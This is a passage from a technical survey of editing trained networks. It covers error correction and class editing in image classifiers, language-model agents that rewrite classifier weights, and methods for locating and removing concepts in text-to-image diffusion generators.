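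AlphaEdit's own results show that its guarantee about keys falls well short of guaranteeing behaviour. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3, the model's score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent. Suresh and Hariharan's (2026) *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* obtained almost the same final score (69.0) and found that performance held up to 3,000 edits but deteriorated after about 5,000.

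### How many errors X-Edit fixes, and at what cost

The main experiments cover six tasks. Four come from MedMNIST, a collection of medical image benchmarks, and two involve judging the stage of liver fibrosis. In each task the researchers edited the network to correct its errors on validation images, then measured its accuracy on a separate test set. The table shows the change in test accuracy in percentage points and, in brackets, the number of errors each of the two editing methods fixed. Retraining uses all the original data as well as the misclassified images.

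| Task | Test images | X-Edit | Learned mask | Fine-tuning | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 3,421 | −0.36 (14 of 14) | −3.27 (12) | −0.94 | −0.29 |
| Skin (DermaMNIST) | 2,005 | −1.00 (92 of 93) | −28.38 (77) | −4.04 | −0.30 |
| Abdominal organs | 17,778 | +0.23 (3 of 3) | +0.06 (3) | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Retina | 400 | −0.50 (38 of 38) | −9.25 (27) | −3.50 | +1.50 |
| Liver fibrosis, task 1 | 141 | −5.68 (11 of 11) | −33.33 (6) | −29.79 | −11.35 |
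| Liver fibrosis, task 2 | 141 | −4.25 (8 of 8) | 0.00 (1) | −56.74 | −1.42 |

X-Edit fixed 166 of 167 errors and usually did much less damage than fine-tuning or the learned mask. Fine-tuning fixed every error, but it left accuracy on the second liver task at no more than 43.26 per cent, even though that task has only two possible answers. Perhaps most of the eight errors had the same correct label, and the network learned to give that label to nearly every image.

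Retraining reduced accuracy less than X-Edit did on four of the six tasks, although it fixed only four of the eight errors on the second liver task. It was also faster on the retina images, taking 0.63 seconds per correction compared with 0.91 for X-Edit. X-Edit was much faster on large datasets such as the organ scans, where it took about half a second per correction and retraining took 240 seconds. Retraining may be the better choice when the dataset is small and still available.

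The comparison probably favors X-Edit somewhat. *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* designed and tested the learned mask for correcting one image at a time, and left correcting many images for future work. Here the mask was used to correct 93 skin images in one network. The fine-tuning baselines also look weak. Adding a penalty on weight changes produced the same loss of accuracy as plain fine-tuning, to two decimal places, on every task. The penalty was presumably too small, and a stronger one might have narrowed the gap with X-Edit.

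The liver test used only 141 images, so X-Edit's loss of 4.25 points is a net loss of six correct diagnoses, against eight corrections. Fine-tuning lost 80. The difference between the methods is too large to be due to sampling chance, but the exact damage from X-Edit on this task is uncertain. For the skin task, *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) found that 1,006 of the 7,470 lesions in DermaMNIST appear in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. Some test images therefore show the same lesion as an anchor, so the one-point loss on this task may understate the loss on new patients.

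The fix rate has a more basic limitation, because it counts successes only on the edited images. It measures reliability but not generalisation, since there is no second set of similar errors to test whether the correction carries over. Test accuracy gives only weak evidence of generalisation. After three corrections, the organ classifier labelled about 41 more test images correctly, which may reflect generalisation. On the other five tasks, the edits caused more test errors than they fixed.

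*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) had already separated these questions. It tests a repaired network on the inputs it was meant to fix, on similar inputs, and on dissimilar inputs where accuracy might drop. Its guarantee is the reverse of X-Edit's, because the repair is certain to work on the specified inputs but the damage elsewhere has to be measured.

Throughout this work, there is a trade-off between fixing errors and preserving accuracy. On another set of pathology images, searching longer for each value, like editing more layers, made X-Edit fix more errors but reduced test accuracy further. A single score can hide this trade-off. The paper divides the accuracy lost by the number of errors fixed, which gives the learned mask a perfect score on the second liver task, although it fixed only one of the eight errors.

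Editing a different part of the network might ease the trade-off. Huang, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *Model Editing for Vision Transformers*, found that attention influences a vision transformer's predictions more than the feed-forward layers do. Their method identifies the attention heads most responsible for an error, removes the corresponding features, and learns a projection that helps keep other predictions stable. They report better generalisation and locality than earlier methods. X-Edit's experiments do not include this method, so it is unclear which does less damage.

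### Editing a whole class

Instead of correcting images one by one, Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, change how a network treats an entire class. Many classifiers start as general-purpose networks that someone then fine-tunes for a particular task. A Class Vector is the average shift that fine-tuning caused in the features of one class, measured just before the classification head:

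κ_c = average features of class c after fine-tuning − average features of class c before it

Kim and Do make a network forget a class by adding −1.5κ_c to the features of that class's images. Subtracting κ_c once would return the class average to where it was before fine-tuning, and the extra half moves it further in the same direction. They can also combine vectors. The vector for snowy pictures of an object minus the vector for ordinary pictures of it should represent snow, and subtracting the result should help the network ignore snow.

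There are two ways to apply such a vector. Steering is an activation edit that needs no training. It adds the vector to the features during a run, but only if they are similar enough to the average for the target class. A weight edit instead trains a small part of the network until images of the class produce the shifted features without steering. For forgetting, one reference image was enough, and the training adjusted only the normalisation weights in the last layer.

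Other classes should be largely unaffected because of a pattern called neural collapse. Late in training, the features of each class gather tightly around their average, and the averages spread out evenly, so moving one cluster barely disturbs the rest. Kim and Do acknowledge that this may fail when a class varies widely, labels are noisy, or some classes have few examples.

They tested forgetting on a vision transformer, with five target classes in each dataset. The table gives accuracy on the target class and then on the other classes. Gradient ascent, the comparison method, trains the network to do badly on the target class.

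| Images | Before | Steering | Weight edit | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9 / 99.8 | 0.0 / 99.7 | 0.0 / 96.2 | 0.0 / 43.4 |
| Traffic signs | 99.6 / 99.2 | 0.0 / 98.6 | 0.0 / 93.4 | 0.0 / 15.6 |
| Aerial scenes | 99.3 / 96.8 | 28.2 / 94.6 | 10.0 / 90.7 | 0.0 / 2.5 |
| Textures | 73.5 / 82.3 | 13.5 / 78.1 | 15.2 / 72.9 | 0.0 / 13.6 |

A random vector of the same length left accuracy on the target digits at 99.9 per cent, so the vector's direction matters, not just its length. The weight edit also worked on digits in three convolutional networks and on news topics in BERT, a text transformer. The method therefore works with other architectures, and even with text input, as long as the output is a class.

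The results for correcting errors are less distinctive, because the weight edit only slightly outperformed a method based on Santurkar and colleagues' work, which trains the network to match individual images to their target classes. On the snowy photographs that Santurkar and colleagues collected, one network's accuracy rose from 55.2 per cent to 69.7 with steering, 72.0 with the matching method and 72.7 with the weight edit. For objects carrying the word "iPod", accuracy rose from 48.9 per cent to 97.7 with the matching method and 98.9 with the weight edit. The iPod test images were altered versions of a small set of pictures covering six classes, so they provide little evidence about new objects.

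Like steering, Kim and Do's weight edit leaves the classification head unchanged. Both methods move the features across the same decision boundaries, and the practical difference is how long the change lasts. Kim and Do argue that steering cannot change the rules in a network's weights and leaves its decision boundaries where they were, but their edit doesn't move the head's boundaries either.

### A verdict, a rule or a belief

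X-Edit's results show that the edit changed how the network classified particular images. The method searches for any value that produces the right label, and nothing in the procedure specifies what distinguishes a melanoma from a mole. If the correction also worked on new photographs of similar lesions, it would be reasonable to say that the edit had changed a rule.

Class Vectors change a rule about which answer the network gives, since one edit alters the label of nearly every image in a class. But when a network "forgets" the digit five through an edit to its last layer, the earlier layers still process fives exactly as before. A new classification head attached to those layers could probably recognise the digit, which matters if the purpose of forgetting is to protect privacy.

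The snow edit is closer to a changed belief, because it concerns what snow indicates about an object. By the standards applied to other stored associations, it would count as one only if the change also appeared in other uses of the same features, such as counting vehicles, and the network could still use snow to recognise a ski slope. The accuracy figures for snowy objects do not test either condition.

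*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found that edits to language models often succeed through shortcuts, which standard tests miss because they contain no negative examples, such as negated versions of the edited statement. For a corrected melanoma, the nearest equivalent to a negative example would be a harmless mole that looks like it. A network that now labels both as melanoma has learned to give a new answer to a certain appearance, and a fix rate of 92 out of 93 would not show the difference.

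## Language-model agents that edit the weights of image classifiers

Formulas and learned masks are fixed procedures that a user applies to a network. In November 2026, researchers began using a general-purpose language model to inspect a network, decide what to change and write the new weights. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) named this practice weight-space programming in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post from MIT. The language model works as an agent, taking many steps and often using software tools. It can measure and calculate, but it cannot train the network or use gradients, the slopes that ordinary training uses to adjust each weight.

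The best-known experiment was on a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which often repeats the same lines until it reaches its length limit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found a direction in the activations that accompanies this looping and subtracted it from 131,072 weights in two layers, or 0.016 per cent of the network. Qwen's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that the edit removed an obstacle and did not add mathematical ability. Another small model, Gemma 3 270M, rarely loops, and Astra could raise its score only from 6.8 to 7.7 per cent.

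Critics soon questioned how much the agent had understood. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, showed that most of Astra's search for the Qwen edit amounted to solving a linear program, a standard optimisation problem, by trial and error. Astra spent about eight hours on it, while an ordinary solver did the same job in a few minutes and changed an eighth as many weights. Takehi and colleagues also reported that Astra could read a small network's raw weights and name the game the network had learned to play. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, replied that the prompt had labelled the network's inputs with terms such as "agent" and "moving objects", and that three lines of code turn the first layer into a picture in which a person could recognise several of the games. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can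 read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, added that the reading and repairing experiments used different techniques, so success at one is no evidence about the other.

### Editing a classifier without seeing the images

Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, brought the practice to image classifiers, both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Their agents handle three kinds of request:

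- relabel a concept, for example by moving one species of bird to a different class
- fix a confusion, where the network mistakes images of one class for another
- fix a subgroup, such as sketches of one class that the network gets wrong.

Each request comes with five or eight support images, labelled with the class the network should assign them, and 64 reference images, labelled with the network's current predictions, which should stay the same. The agent never sees the images, and its tools return only the network's weights and its predictions and activations for them. It can make 20 probes (runs of the network on these images), 30 reads of up to 512 numbers each, and 8 edits of up to 65,536 weights each. It cannot add layers and is not told how the network was trained.

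Ropinski and Kranz then test the edited network on images the agent had no access to. Their net score is the success rate minus the side-effect rate. If 80 per cent of the test images of a relabelled bird move to the new class and 10 per cent of other images also change class, the net score is 0.70. Unlike a count of corrected images, the net score covers both generalisation and locality.

The two main agents were GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They could edit any layer, but in a preliminary study over 90 per cent of Opus's edits changed the classification head. In the full experiments, Astra changed the head's weights in 291 of 292 edits and Opus in 296 of 308. Only 18 edits changed anything earlier in the network, and 17 of those adjusted the last step before the features reach the head.

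Opus's head edits also had much the same shape in every task. They were rank-one, they changed only the rows of weights for the old and new classes, and they involved between 2 and 8 per cent of the features. Ropinski and Kranz summarise such edits in a formula:

W′ = W₀ + β (e_t − e_y) dᵀ

Here W₀ is the head's weight matrix, e_t and e_y select the rows of the new class t and the old class y, d selects the features to use, and β is the step size. In the simpler of two versions, d is 1 for the eight features whose average strength on the support images most exceeds their average on the reference images, and 0 for all others. The other version sets d to the full difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, and first removes from W₀ the component of each class's weights along that direction.

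The step is just large enough to make the support images prefer the new class by an average margin of 1:

β = (m + 1) / (2 μᵀd)

where m is the old class's average lead on the support images and μ is their average feature vector. (Fixed limits keep β from becoming extreme.) Suppose the eight chosen features add up to 4 on the average support image, and the old class leads by 3. Then β is 4/8, or 0.5. The edit adds 0.5 to eight weights in the new class's row and subtracts 0.5 from eight in the old class's row. The new class's score rises by 2 and the old one's falls by 2, which turns a deficit of 3 into a lead of 1. On a reference image where the same features add up to only 0.4, each score moves by 0.2, which will rarely change the label.

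This edit resembles the older rank-one edits of a layer, with an image's features as the key and the class scores as the value. To protect other images, the older formula uses a summary of many stored keys, while this one uses 64 reference images to identify which features to avoid.

### Rehearsing edits during training

Training a classifier only for accuracy does nothing to keep a concept in a few features that an edit can isolate. Ropinski and Kranz therefore developed edit-ready training, which makes trial edits during training. At each step, it takes four images of a concept, such as one bird species, and uses the formula to compute a temporary head that moves the concept to another class. It then checks whether four other images of the concept get the new class and whether predictions for unrelated images stay the same. It adjusts all the network's weights to reduce both kinds of error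 and discards the temporary head. The trial edits exclude the concepts that the agents will later have to relabel.

The table compares net scores for standard and edit-ready networks in four of the nine settings, along with the average over all nine.

| Setting | Astra, standard | Astra, edit-ready | Opus, standard | Opus, edit-ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-30 (ImageNet photographs), confusion | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
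| Waterbirds, relabelling, vision transformer | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100 (small images), relabelling, ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| PACS, sketches, vision transformer | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Average of nine settings | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Edit-ready training helps most where standard networks are hard to edit, and makes almost no difference where they are easy to edit. The exact edit rehearsed during training seems to matter little. An older method that rehearses gradient steps averaged 0.71 with Astra and 0.68 with Opus, and edit-ready training did not differ from it significantly. Varying the rehearsed formula also made no reliable difference. Edit-ready training does reduce the size of the edit an agent needs. For one Waterbirds network, Opus's change to the head was about five times as large after standard training as after edit-ready training.

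With every training method, the edits reduced accuracy on the full test sets, leaving it 3 to 4 percentage points below that of the unedited network. That is a large loss for reclassifying one species of bird, and a hospital or a car maker would be unlikely to accept it for a single correction.

### What an edit to the head leaves alone

An edit to the head changes the class scores but not the features that enter the head, for any image. After Opus has moved a bird to another class, the network's internal representation of the bird is therefore unchanged, and a new head could still recover the original class, as with the digit that Kim and Do's network forgot.

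Editing only the classifier's head is enough for some requests. Moving a bird species from one class to another changes only the naming convention, so the model's features for the bird can stay the same. A confusion between two classes may also come from the head, if the features distinguish the classes but the head gives those features the wrong weights. But if the features are the same for both classes, no change to the head can separate them.

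In its simplest form, a stored association can be a single weight in the head, such as the one that links a wheel feature to the score for "car". Lowering that weight weakens the link without affecting "bus" or "bicycle". This makes a head edit more precise than Santurkar and colleagues' method of redirecting one concept to another, which cannot target one class alone. However, it works only if the head receives a separate feature for wheels. If an earlier layer has merged wheels, windows and road into a general feature for cars, no weight in the head corresponds to wheels alone, and the edit has to be made in an earlier layer.

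In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 210 tasks with small networks. One task required a simple rewrite of the head of a classifier for 20 pet breeds, so that it predicted ten new classes, each combining two breeds that look alike. All ten attempts failed because GPT-6 Astra averaged the two breeds' weights or used something close to the average. Suppose a photograph scores 6 for its own breed, 2 for the similar breed and 5 for an unrelated class. The averaged weights give the correct combined class a score of 4, so the classifier picks the unrelated class.

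Taking the larger of the two weights for each feature works better. The features in this network are never negative, so the combined class always scores at least as high as either breed did, here at least 6. This rule passed on eight of the ten networks. When Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani told Astra in the instructions that the features are never negative, it found the rule without further help and also passed eight. Astra could have tested its first answer on images within its budget of 50 runs, but it submitted all ten without testing.

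### Faults deeper in the network

Agents can edit earlier layers when the fault is there. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, studied faults that arise when someone moves a trained vision model to a new system. For example, conversion software may flip the filters of a convolutional layer or store a block of weights with its axes in the wrong order. The model still runs, but less accurately. A Claude Opus 5.5 agent received the weights and some images, and could run the network up to 50 times. It had to identify the fault and undo it by editing weights. Except in the first round of experiments, it also had to work out whether there was a fault at all.

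Over 183 runs, the agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and did not edit any of the 21 sound models. A repair means recovering at least 80 per cent of the lost performance. Standard remedies such as fine-tuning often made sound models worse.

On ResNets the agent relied on a record that training leaves behind. These networks contain normalisation layers, which store the mean and variance that each channel's activations had during training. The agent ran the faulty model on new images and compared the new statistics with the stored ones. In its simplest form, the deviation of a layer is

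d = median over channels of |log(measured variance / stored variance)|

The first layer whose deviation from the stored statistics stands out is the likely site of the fault. The kind of deviation can also show what the fault is. When the researchers reversed the sign of a layer's weights, for example, the measured mean was the negative of the stored mean, while the variances still matched.

This method needs reliable reference statistics for the model's activations. In twelve runs the agent declared a faulty model sound, and in all twelve the model had no usable statistics. Nine of these misses were on a vision transformer, which stores none, and three were on an object detector whose stored statistics did not match its activations even when the detector was sound. When Li and colleagues supplied reference statistics for the transformer, the agent repaired 8 of 12 faulty versions and missed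 none, compared with 4 repaired and 4 missed without them.

Li and colleagues also asked whether the job needs an agent. After the main experiments, they used what they had learned from the agent's solutions to write an ordinary script that tries a list of known faults. It repaired 30 of 48 faulty models, compared with the agent's 33. They then invented five kinds of fault, chosen because the script's list did not cover them. The agent repaired all 15 models with these faults and the script repaired 4. The researchers acknowledge that adding five entries to the list would have covered these faults, but the agent works without anyone having to write a list.

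A flipped filter contradicts the statistics stored during training, whereas a mistaken association, such as a link between wheels and "car", agrees with them because it was already present when the network recorded them. In one test, Li and colleagues removed the contradiction by recomputing all the statistics after flipping filters in six layers. The agent still repaired all three models, using 47 or 48 of its 50 runs, because the flipped filters had a spatial pattern that was reversed relative to other layers. A learned association may not leave that kind of sign either, since it is a normal product of training.

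### Undoing what a network has learned

Another of Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's tasks comes closer to correcting a belief. They took a pet-breed classifier and trained its last layers further on mislabelled photographs, so that it confused breeds within two groups of similar-looking ones. GPT-6 Astra then had to undo the damage without being given any photographs. It passed most of the cases in which the faulty training had lasted half a round, but only 8 of the 27 in which it had lasted one, two, four or eight rounds. In a version with three groups of breeds, it passed 12 of 43 cases. In all 43, it chose the size of the repair by judgement and never ran the repaired network.

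The same pattern holds across the benchmark. Astra passed all 59 repairs in which the weights alone determine the right answer, but only 25 of the 79 that depended on how the network treats photographs Astra could not see. This limit may be temporary. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani gave eight models 30 of the cases on which Astra had done worst, including three of these breed repairs. GPT-6 Astra had passed 13 of the 30, while the newer Astra 6.2 passed 29 and was the only model to solve the breed repairs. Choosing cases that GPT-6 Astra did badly on exaggerates the gap between the two models, but the rise from 13 to 29 is large enough that much of it could be real progress.

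An agent also needs to recognise when no edit will work, in which case it should leave the weights alone. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested this in *WeightBench* by mixing hard but possible requests with requests for knowledge that the network never acquired. Three Claude models scored between 0.49 and 0.50 on average, about the same as guessing, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.26. The scores may be somewhat too low, because the benchmark gives zero to any run that its automatic audit flags, and nobody had yet reviewed the flagged runs.

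The benchmark's networks include language models, so the result may not carry over directly to image classifiers, but image classifiers pose the same problem. If a classifier confuses two breeds because its features do not distinguish them, editing the head can only move errors from one breed to the other. Li and colleagues' agent was good at leaving sound models alone, but this is easier than handling an impossible request, where the agent has to recognise that a real fault cannot be repaired.

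### Locating associations or searching for edits

An agent could locate an association by working out what each part of the network represents. The evidence on reading weights is discouraging. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the complete weights of small convolutional classifiers as text, with no tools. One was trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes have a well-known standard order. Opus correctly identified the dataset and the two groups that the outputs fall into, vehicles and animals.

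Ahmed then rearranged the outputs so that the vehicles were in positions that normally belong to animals. Opus still found the two groups, but it named the classes by their usual order. It took the outputs for automobiles and trucks to be deer and horses, and it misidentified the classes in all nine pairs that it interpreted. It also described a highly accurate classifier of satellite images as a classifier of animal photographs, and labelled the output for trees "frog". Ahmed concludes that the model combines sound local arithmetic with memories of familiar datasets. The tests show that an agent's explanation of a weight can be wrong even when its arithmetic is right. Using that explanation to edit the "frog" output would change how the network classifies trees. Most of the tests were single runs, and tracing 125,000 weights without a calculator may be too much for any reader, so the results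 do not show what an agent with tools could do.

The agents in Ropinski and Kranz's study had less need to guess because they could measure how the network responded to the support images, which led them to relevant features. Of the eight features that most distinguished the concept from the reference images, Opus's edits included an average of 3.2 to 4.5, compared with at most 1.4 by chance. The first edit achieved most of the final net score but lowered overall accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and later edits recovered much of that loss. When Opus was limited to one edit instead of eight, its net score fell by only about 0.10.

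But finding features that accompany a concept is a weak form of locating. Opus made the same kind of edit in the same layer whether the request concerned birds, sketches or confused classes, so its choice of layer is not evidence of where each association is stored. Ropinski and Kranz applied six scripted edits to standard ResNet-18 networks while choosing which training methods to test, and these provide a rough comparison. The scripts had an average net score of 0.36 to 0.39 on Waterbirds, about the same as the agents' 0.40 and 0.41. On CIFAR-100 they averaged 0.36 to 0.38, well below the agents' 0.64 and 0.68. The agents may have done better there because they judged the size of each change better, since they almost always edited the same place.

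The best evidence that an agent located something comes from Li and colleagues. Their agent repaired the model in 115 of 124 runs when its diagnosis was correct, 8 of 25 when it was partly correct, and none of 13 when it was wrong. An agent that just tried edits until the score improved should sometimes have succeeded even with a wrong diagnosis. However, the agent located damage done to the weights after training. For associations that a classifier learns from its training images, agents have so far found features that accompany a concept and changed how the head uses them. These edits correct many labels but don't show that the agents found a belief.

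## Locating and editing knowledge in text-to-image generators

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion turn a caption into a picture. Because the caption names a subject, researchers can corrupt the name and run a causal trace, as they do with language models. They can also reword the caption to test whether an edit still works. Neither is possible with image classifiers or with the caption-free generators that Bau and colleagues edited in 2020.

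Most text-to-image generators are diffusion models, which have two main parts. A text encoder turns the caption into one vector for each token. A denoiser starts from a grid of random noise and removes some of it at each step, often over about 50 steps, until a picture remains. In Stable Diffusion, the encoder is CLIP's text encoder, and the denoiser is a U-Net, a largely convolutional network that first shrinks the grid and then enlarges it again. The caption enters the U-Net through cross-attention layers, where each point of the image draws on the caption's vectors. For example, a point where a vase is forming can draw mainly on the vector for "vase".

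### Tracing a caption through the generator

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, applied causal tracing to Stable Diffusion, using 1,344 captions about objects, styles, colours and actions. They first generated an image from a caption such as "A bicycle in the style of Monet". They then added random noise to the word vectors for "Monet", which removed the style from the image. In a third run, they kept the noise but, at every denoising step, reset one of the denoiser's 70 layers to its activations from the first run. They used CLIP to score how well each restored image matched the original caption, which is a rough measure of success.

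Many layers in the denoiser could restore the image, especially in the half that enlarges the grid. Different attributes depended on different layers. The first self-attention layer, which combines information from different points in the image, restored style but not objects, colours or actions. A cross-attention layer in the middle restored only actions. Most cross-attention layers had little effect, even though the caption enters the denoiser through them.

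In the text encoder, by contrast, all four attributes depended on only one of the 24 layers, the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues had found the early site in feed-forward layers near the middle of the network.

The denoiser traces are cruder than those in language models because the restored layer covers the whole image at every step, whereas Meng and colleagues restored one layer at one token. The clean run may already have started to render the bicycle in Monet's style when the layer's activations are taken from it, so restoring them can copy part of that picture into the corrupted run. In an experiment that supports this reading, Basu and colleagues replaced the entire caption with noise in every cross-attention layer after the restored one, and restoring a certain convolutional block still brought the right object back. The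 block's activations must already have described the object. This makes them a situation representation, and the trace does not show which weights store the link between a name and an appearance.

The encoder result has a different weakness. The first layer comes directly after the corrupted word vectors, so restoring it may simply undo the corruption before it spreads. A successful edit to that layer would be better evidence.

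### A one-second edit to the encoder

Basu and colleagues built such an edit, DiffQuickFix, which changes one weight matrix in the encoder's first self-attention layer. To remove Van Gogh's style, the user supplies the pair "Van Gogh" and "painting". The key k is the vector that enters the matrix for "Van Gogh", and the value v is the vector that the unedited matrix returns for "painting". With several such pairs, the new matrix W is the one that minimises

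Σ |Wkᵢ − vᵢ|² + λ|W − W₀|²

The first term makes the encoder treat "Van Gogh" as it treats "painting". The second keeps W close to the old matrix W₀, with a strength set by λ. The rank-one formula for earlier generators protects the keys that a layer already stores, but this formula does not account for those keys and penalises all changes to the weights equally. The minimum can be computed exactly in less than a second, while fine-tuning the denoiser takes about a thousand times as long.

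The edit removed styles and objects about as well as fine-tuning, as measured by CLIP scores. Removing the styles of 50 artists in one edit lowered the average match between the images and the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. Removing a single concept left the scores for nine others almost unchanged. For example, removing Van Gogh's style had little effect on Monet's. The method could also update facts, such as who the British monarch is. The score for the outdated answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, while the score for the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

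The same edit failed at each of the encoder's other 11 self-attention layers. Tracing and editing results matched much more closely here than in GPT-J, where ROME worked at almost every layer regardless of the tracing results.

Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, found more damage when they used DiffQuickFix to stop Stable Diffusion from producing nudity. The share of unsafe images on a set of risky prompts fell from 24.8 to 7.1 per cent, but the match between image and text on ordinary captions fell from 0.310 to 0.273. They suggest that this is because nudity is more abstract than a style or an object, and often emerges from a combination of cues such as posture and exposed skin. Their own method still changes only the encoder's first block, but it trains that block until the output of the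 last block no longer represents the unwanted concept. The best block to edit may therefore not be the best place to check the edit's effect.

### Withholding a concept from a few layers

The single decisive site in the encoder appeared only in generators that use one CLIP encoder by itself. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on newer generators in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They found no such site in SD-XL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion that combines two CLIP-type encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses a different kind of text encoder called T5. In SD-XL, only about 5 per cent of the denoiser's layers could restore an image, and DeepFloyd's denoiser had no strong site.

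The 2024 paper therefore replaces tracing with a method called LocoGen, which withholds a concept instead of restoring it.

1. Write pairs of captions that differ only in the concept, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and "a house in the style of a painting".
2. Choose a few adjacent cross-attention layers. Give them the second caption while all the others receive the first.
3. Generate images and let CLIP score whether Van Gogh's style is still there.
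4. Repeat this for every run of adjacent layers of that length, and keep the run that removes the style most completely. If none removes it well enough, try a longer run.

Two to five adjacent layers were enough in the Stable Diffusion models. The table gives the number of the first layer in each run.

| Generator | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
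| SD-XL (70 cross-attention layers) | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | varies | varies | varies |

In DeepFloyd the location depended on the caption. The British monarch's appearance was controlled from layer 6 and the US president's from layer 12. Openjourney, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained further on other images, had the same locations as the original, which suggests that the locations depend more on the architecture than on the training images. Five people compared 132 pairs of images made with and without the intervention, and confirmed the expected change in 92.6 per cent of their judgements. Every pair involved the chosen layers, so the comparison shows that those layers matter but not that others matter less.

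LocoGen's results can be consistent with the earlier trace, in which most cross-attention layers had little effect, because the two methods test different things. Tracing tests whether restoring a style to one layer is enough to bring it back when the others lack it, while LocoGen tests whether the style survives when a few layers lack it. If a style needs two layers together, restoring it to either one alone won't bring it back, but withholding it from both will remove it. Because LocoGen examines only cross-attention layers, it can find where information about a style enters the denoiser, but not where the denoiser stores what it needs to paint in that style.

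The matching edit, LocoEdit, changes the weights in the chosen layers so that they treat the first caption like the second. It worked on SD-XL and the other Stable Diffusion models, though it removed style less completely from SD-XL and version 2.1 than from version 1.5. It failed on DeepFloyd, which encodes captions with T5. LocoEdit changes the response to the last token of the subject. This works with CLIP because CLIP processes text from left to right, so the vector for that token can contain information from the words before it. T5 processes text in both directions and spreads information about the subject over later tokens as well.

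### Generators built as transformers

Newer generators such as FLUX replace the U-Net with a transformer. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, searched three of them for artistic styles, celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals and unsafe content. They measured how much each word adds to the image in each block of layers. For word j and image token i, the contribution is

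contribution = |Σ aᵢⱼ vⱼ W_o|

The sum runs over the attention heads. In each head, aᵢⱼ is the image token's attention weight on the word, vⱼ is the word's value vector, and W_o is the matrix that converts this vector into what is added to the image token. The researchers averaged the result over the image, ranked the blocks, and checked the ranking by feeding the top blocks a neutral caption.

Ranking the blocks takes much less computation than trying every run of consecutive blocks, and it works almost as well. When each method chose 6 of the 28 blocks in the generator PixArt-α, trying every run reduced a measure of style from 0.848 to 0.767. The ranking reduced it to 0.778 with about a twenty-eighth of the computation.

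The locations varied between models and between kinds of knowledge. SANA concentrated knowledge in a few blocks, while PixArt-α spread it more widely. In FLUX, knowledge of characters, places and celebrities was more concentrated than knowledge of animals. Locations also varied among artists' styles. In PixArt-α, four blocks accounted for about 80 per cent of the styles, but Van Gogh's required about 12 blocks. Editing the same layer every time is therefore a poor choice for these models.

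Zarei and colleagues also fine-tuned only the selected blocks instead of using closed-form edits. Training 5 of PixArt-α's 28 blocks removed styles about as well as training all of them, disturbed other styles less, and was 15 to 20 per cent faster. Part of the benefit may come from changing fewer weights, as it did with the learned masks in vision transformers.

FLUX poses another obstacle because it processes the caption in a separate branch, whose vectors change from block to block as they exchange information with the image. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) notes that FLUX's successor, FLUX.2, has no single layer where text and image meet. An edit that relies on one fixed vector for "Van Gogh" has a clear target only before the caption enters the transformer, and recent removal methods make their changes at that stage. *TEA* (2026) trains the encoder to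 represent captions that contain the unwanted concept like neutral ones, and leaves the image network frozen. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) replace the narrow layer between the encoder and the image network with one that computes nearly the same output from a small number of separate features. They then disable the features that belong to the concept. On FLUX, this removed styles up to 21 percentage points more accurately than earlier methods.

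An activation edit to a diffusion model has to be made at the right denoising step as well as in the right layer. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traced how features influence one another in a version of FLUX that needs only four denoising steps. The caption branch supplied 89.9 per cent of the influence on image features at the first step and 5.4 per cent at the last. Suppressing the features for "cat" in that branch removed the cat from 72.2 per cent of images when done during the first two steps, and from none when done during the last two.

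### The default colour of a rose

Changing a generator's default comes closer to changing a belief than removing a style does, because removing a style only takes something away from the network. For example, the caption "a pack of roses" doesn't specify a colour, and Stable Diffusion generates red roses. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, call this an implicit assumption. Of the states that researchers have edited in image generators, this is the most like a belief, because it is about the world, it can be wrong or out of date, and the generator has to supply it when the caption does not.

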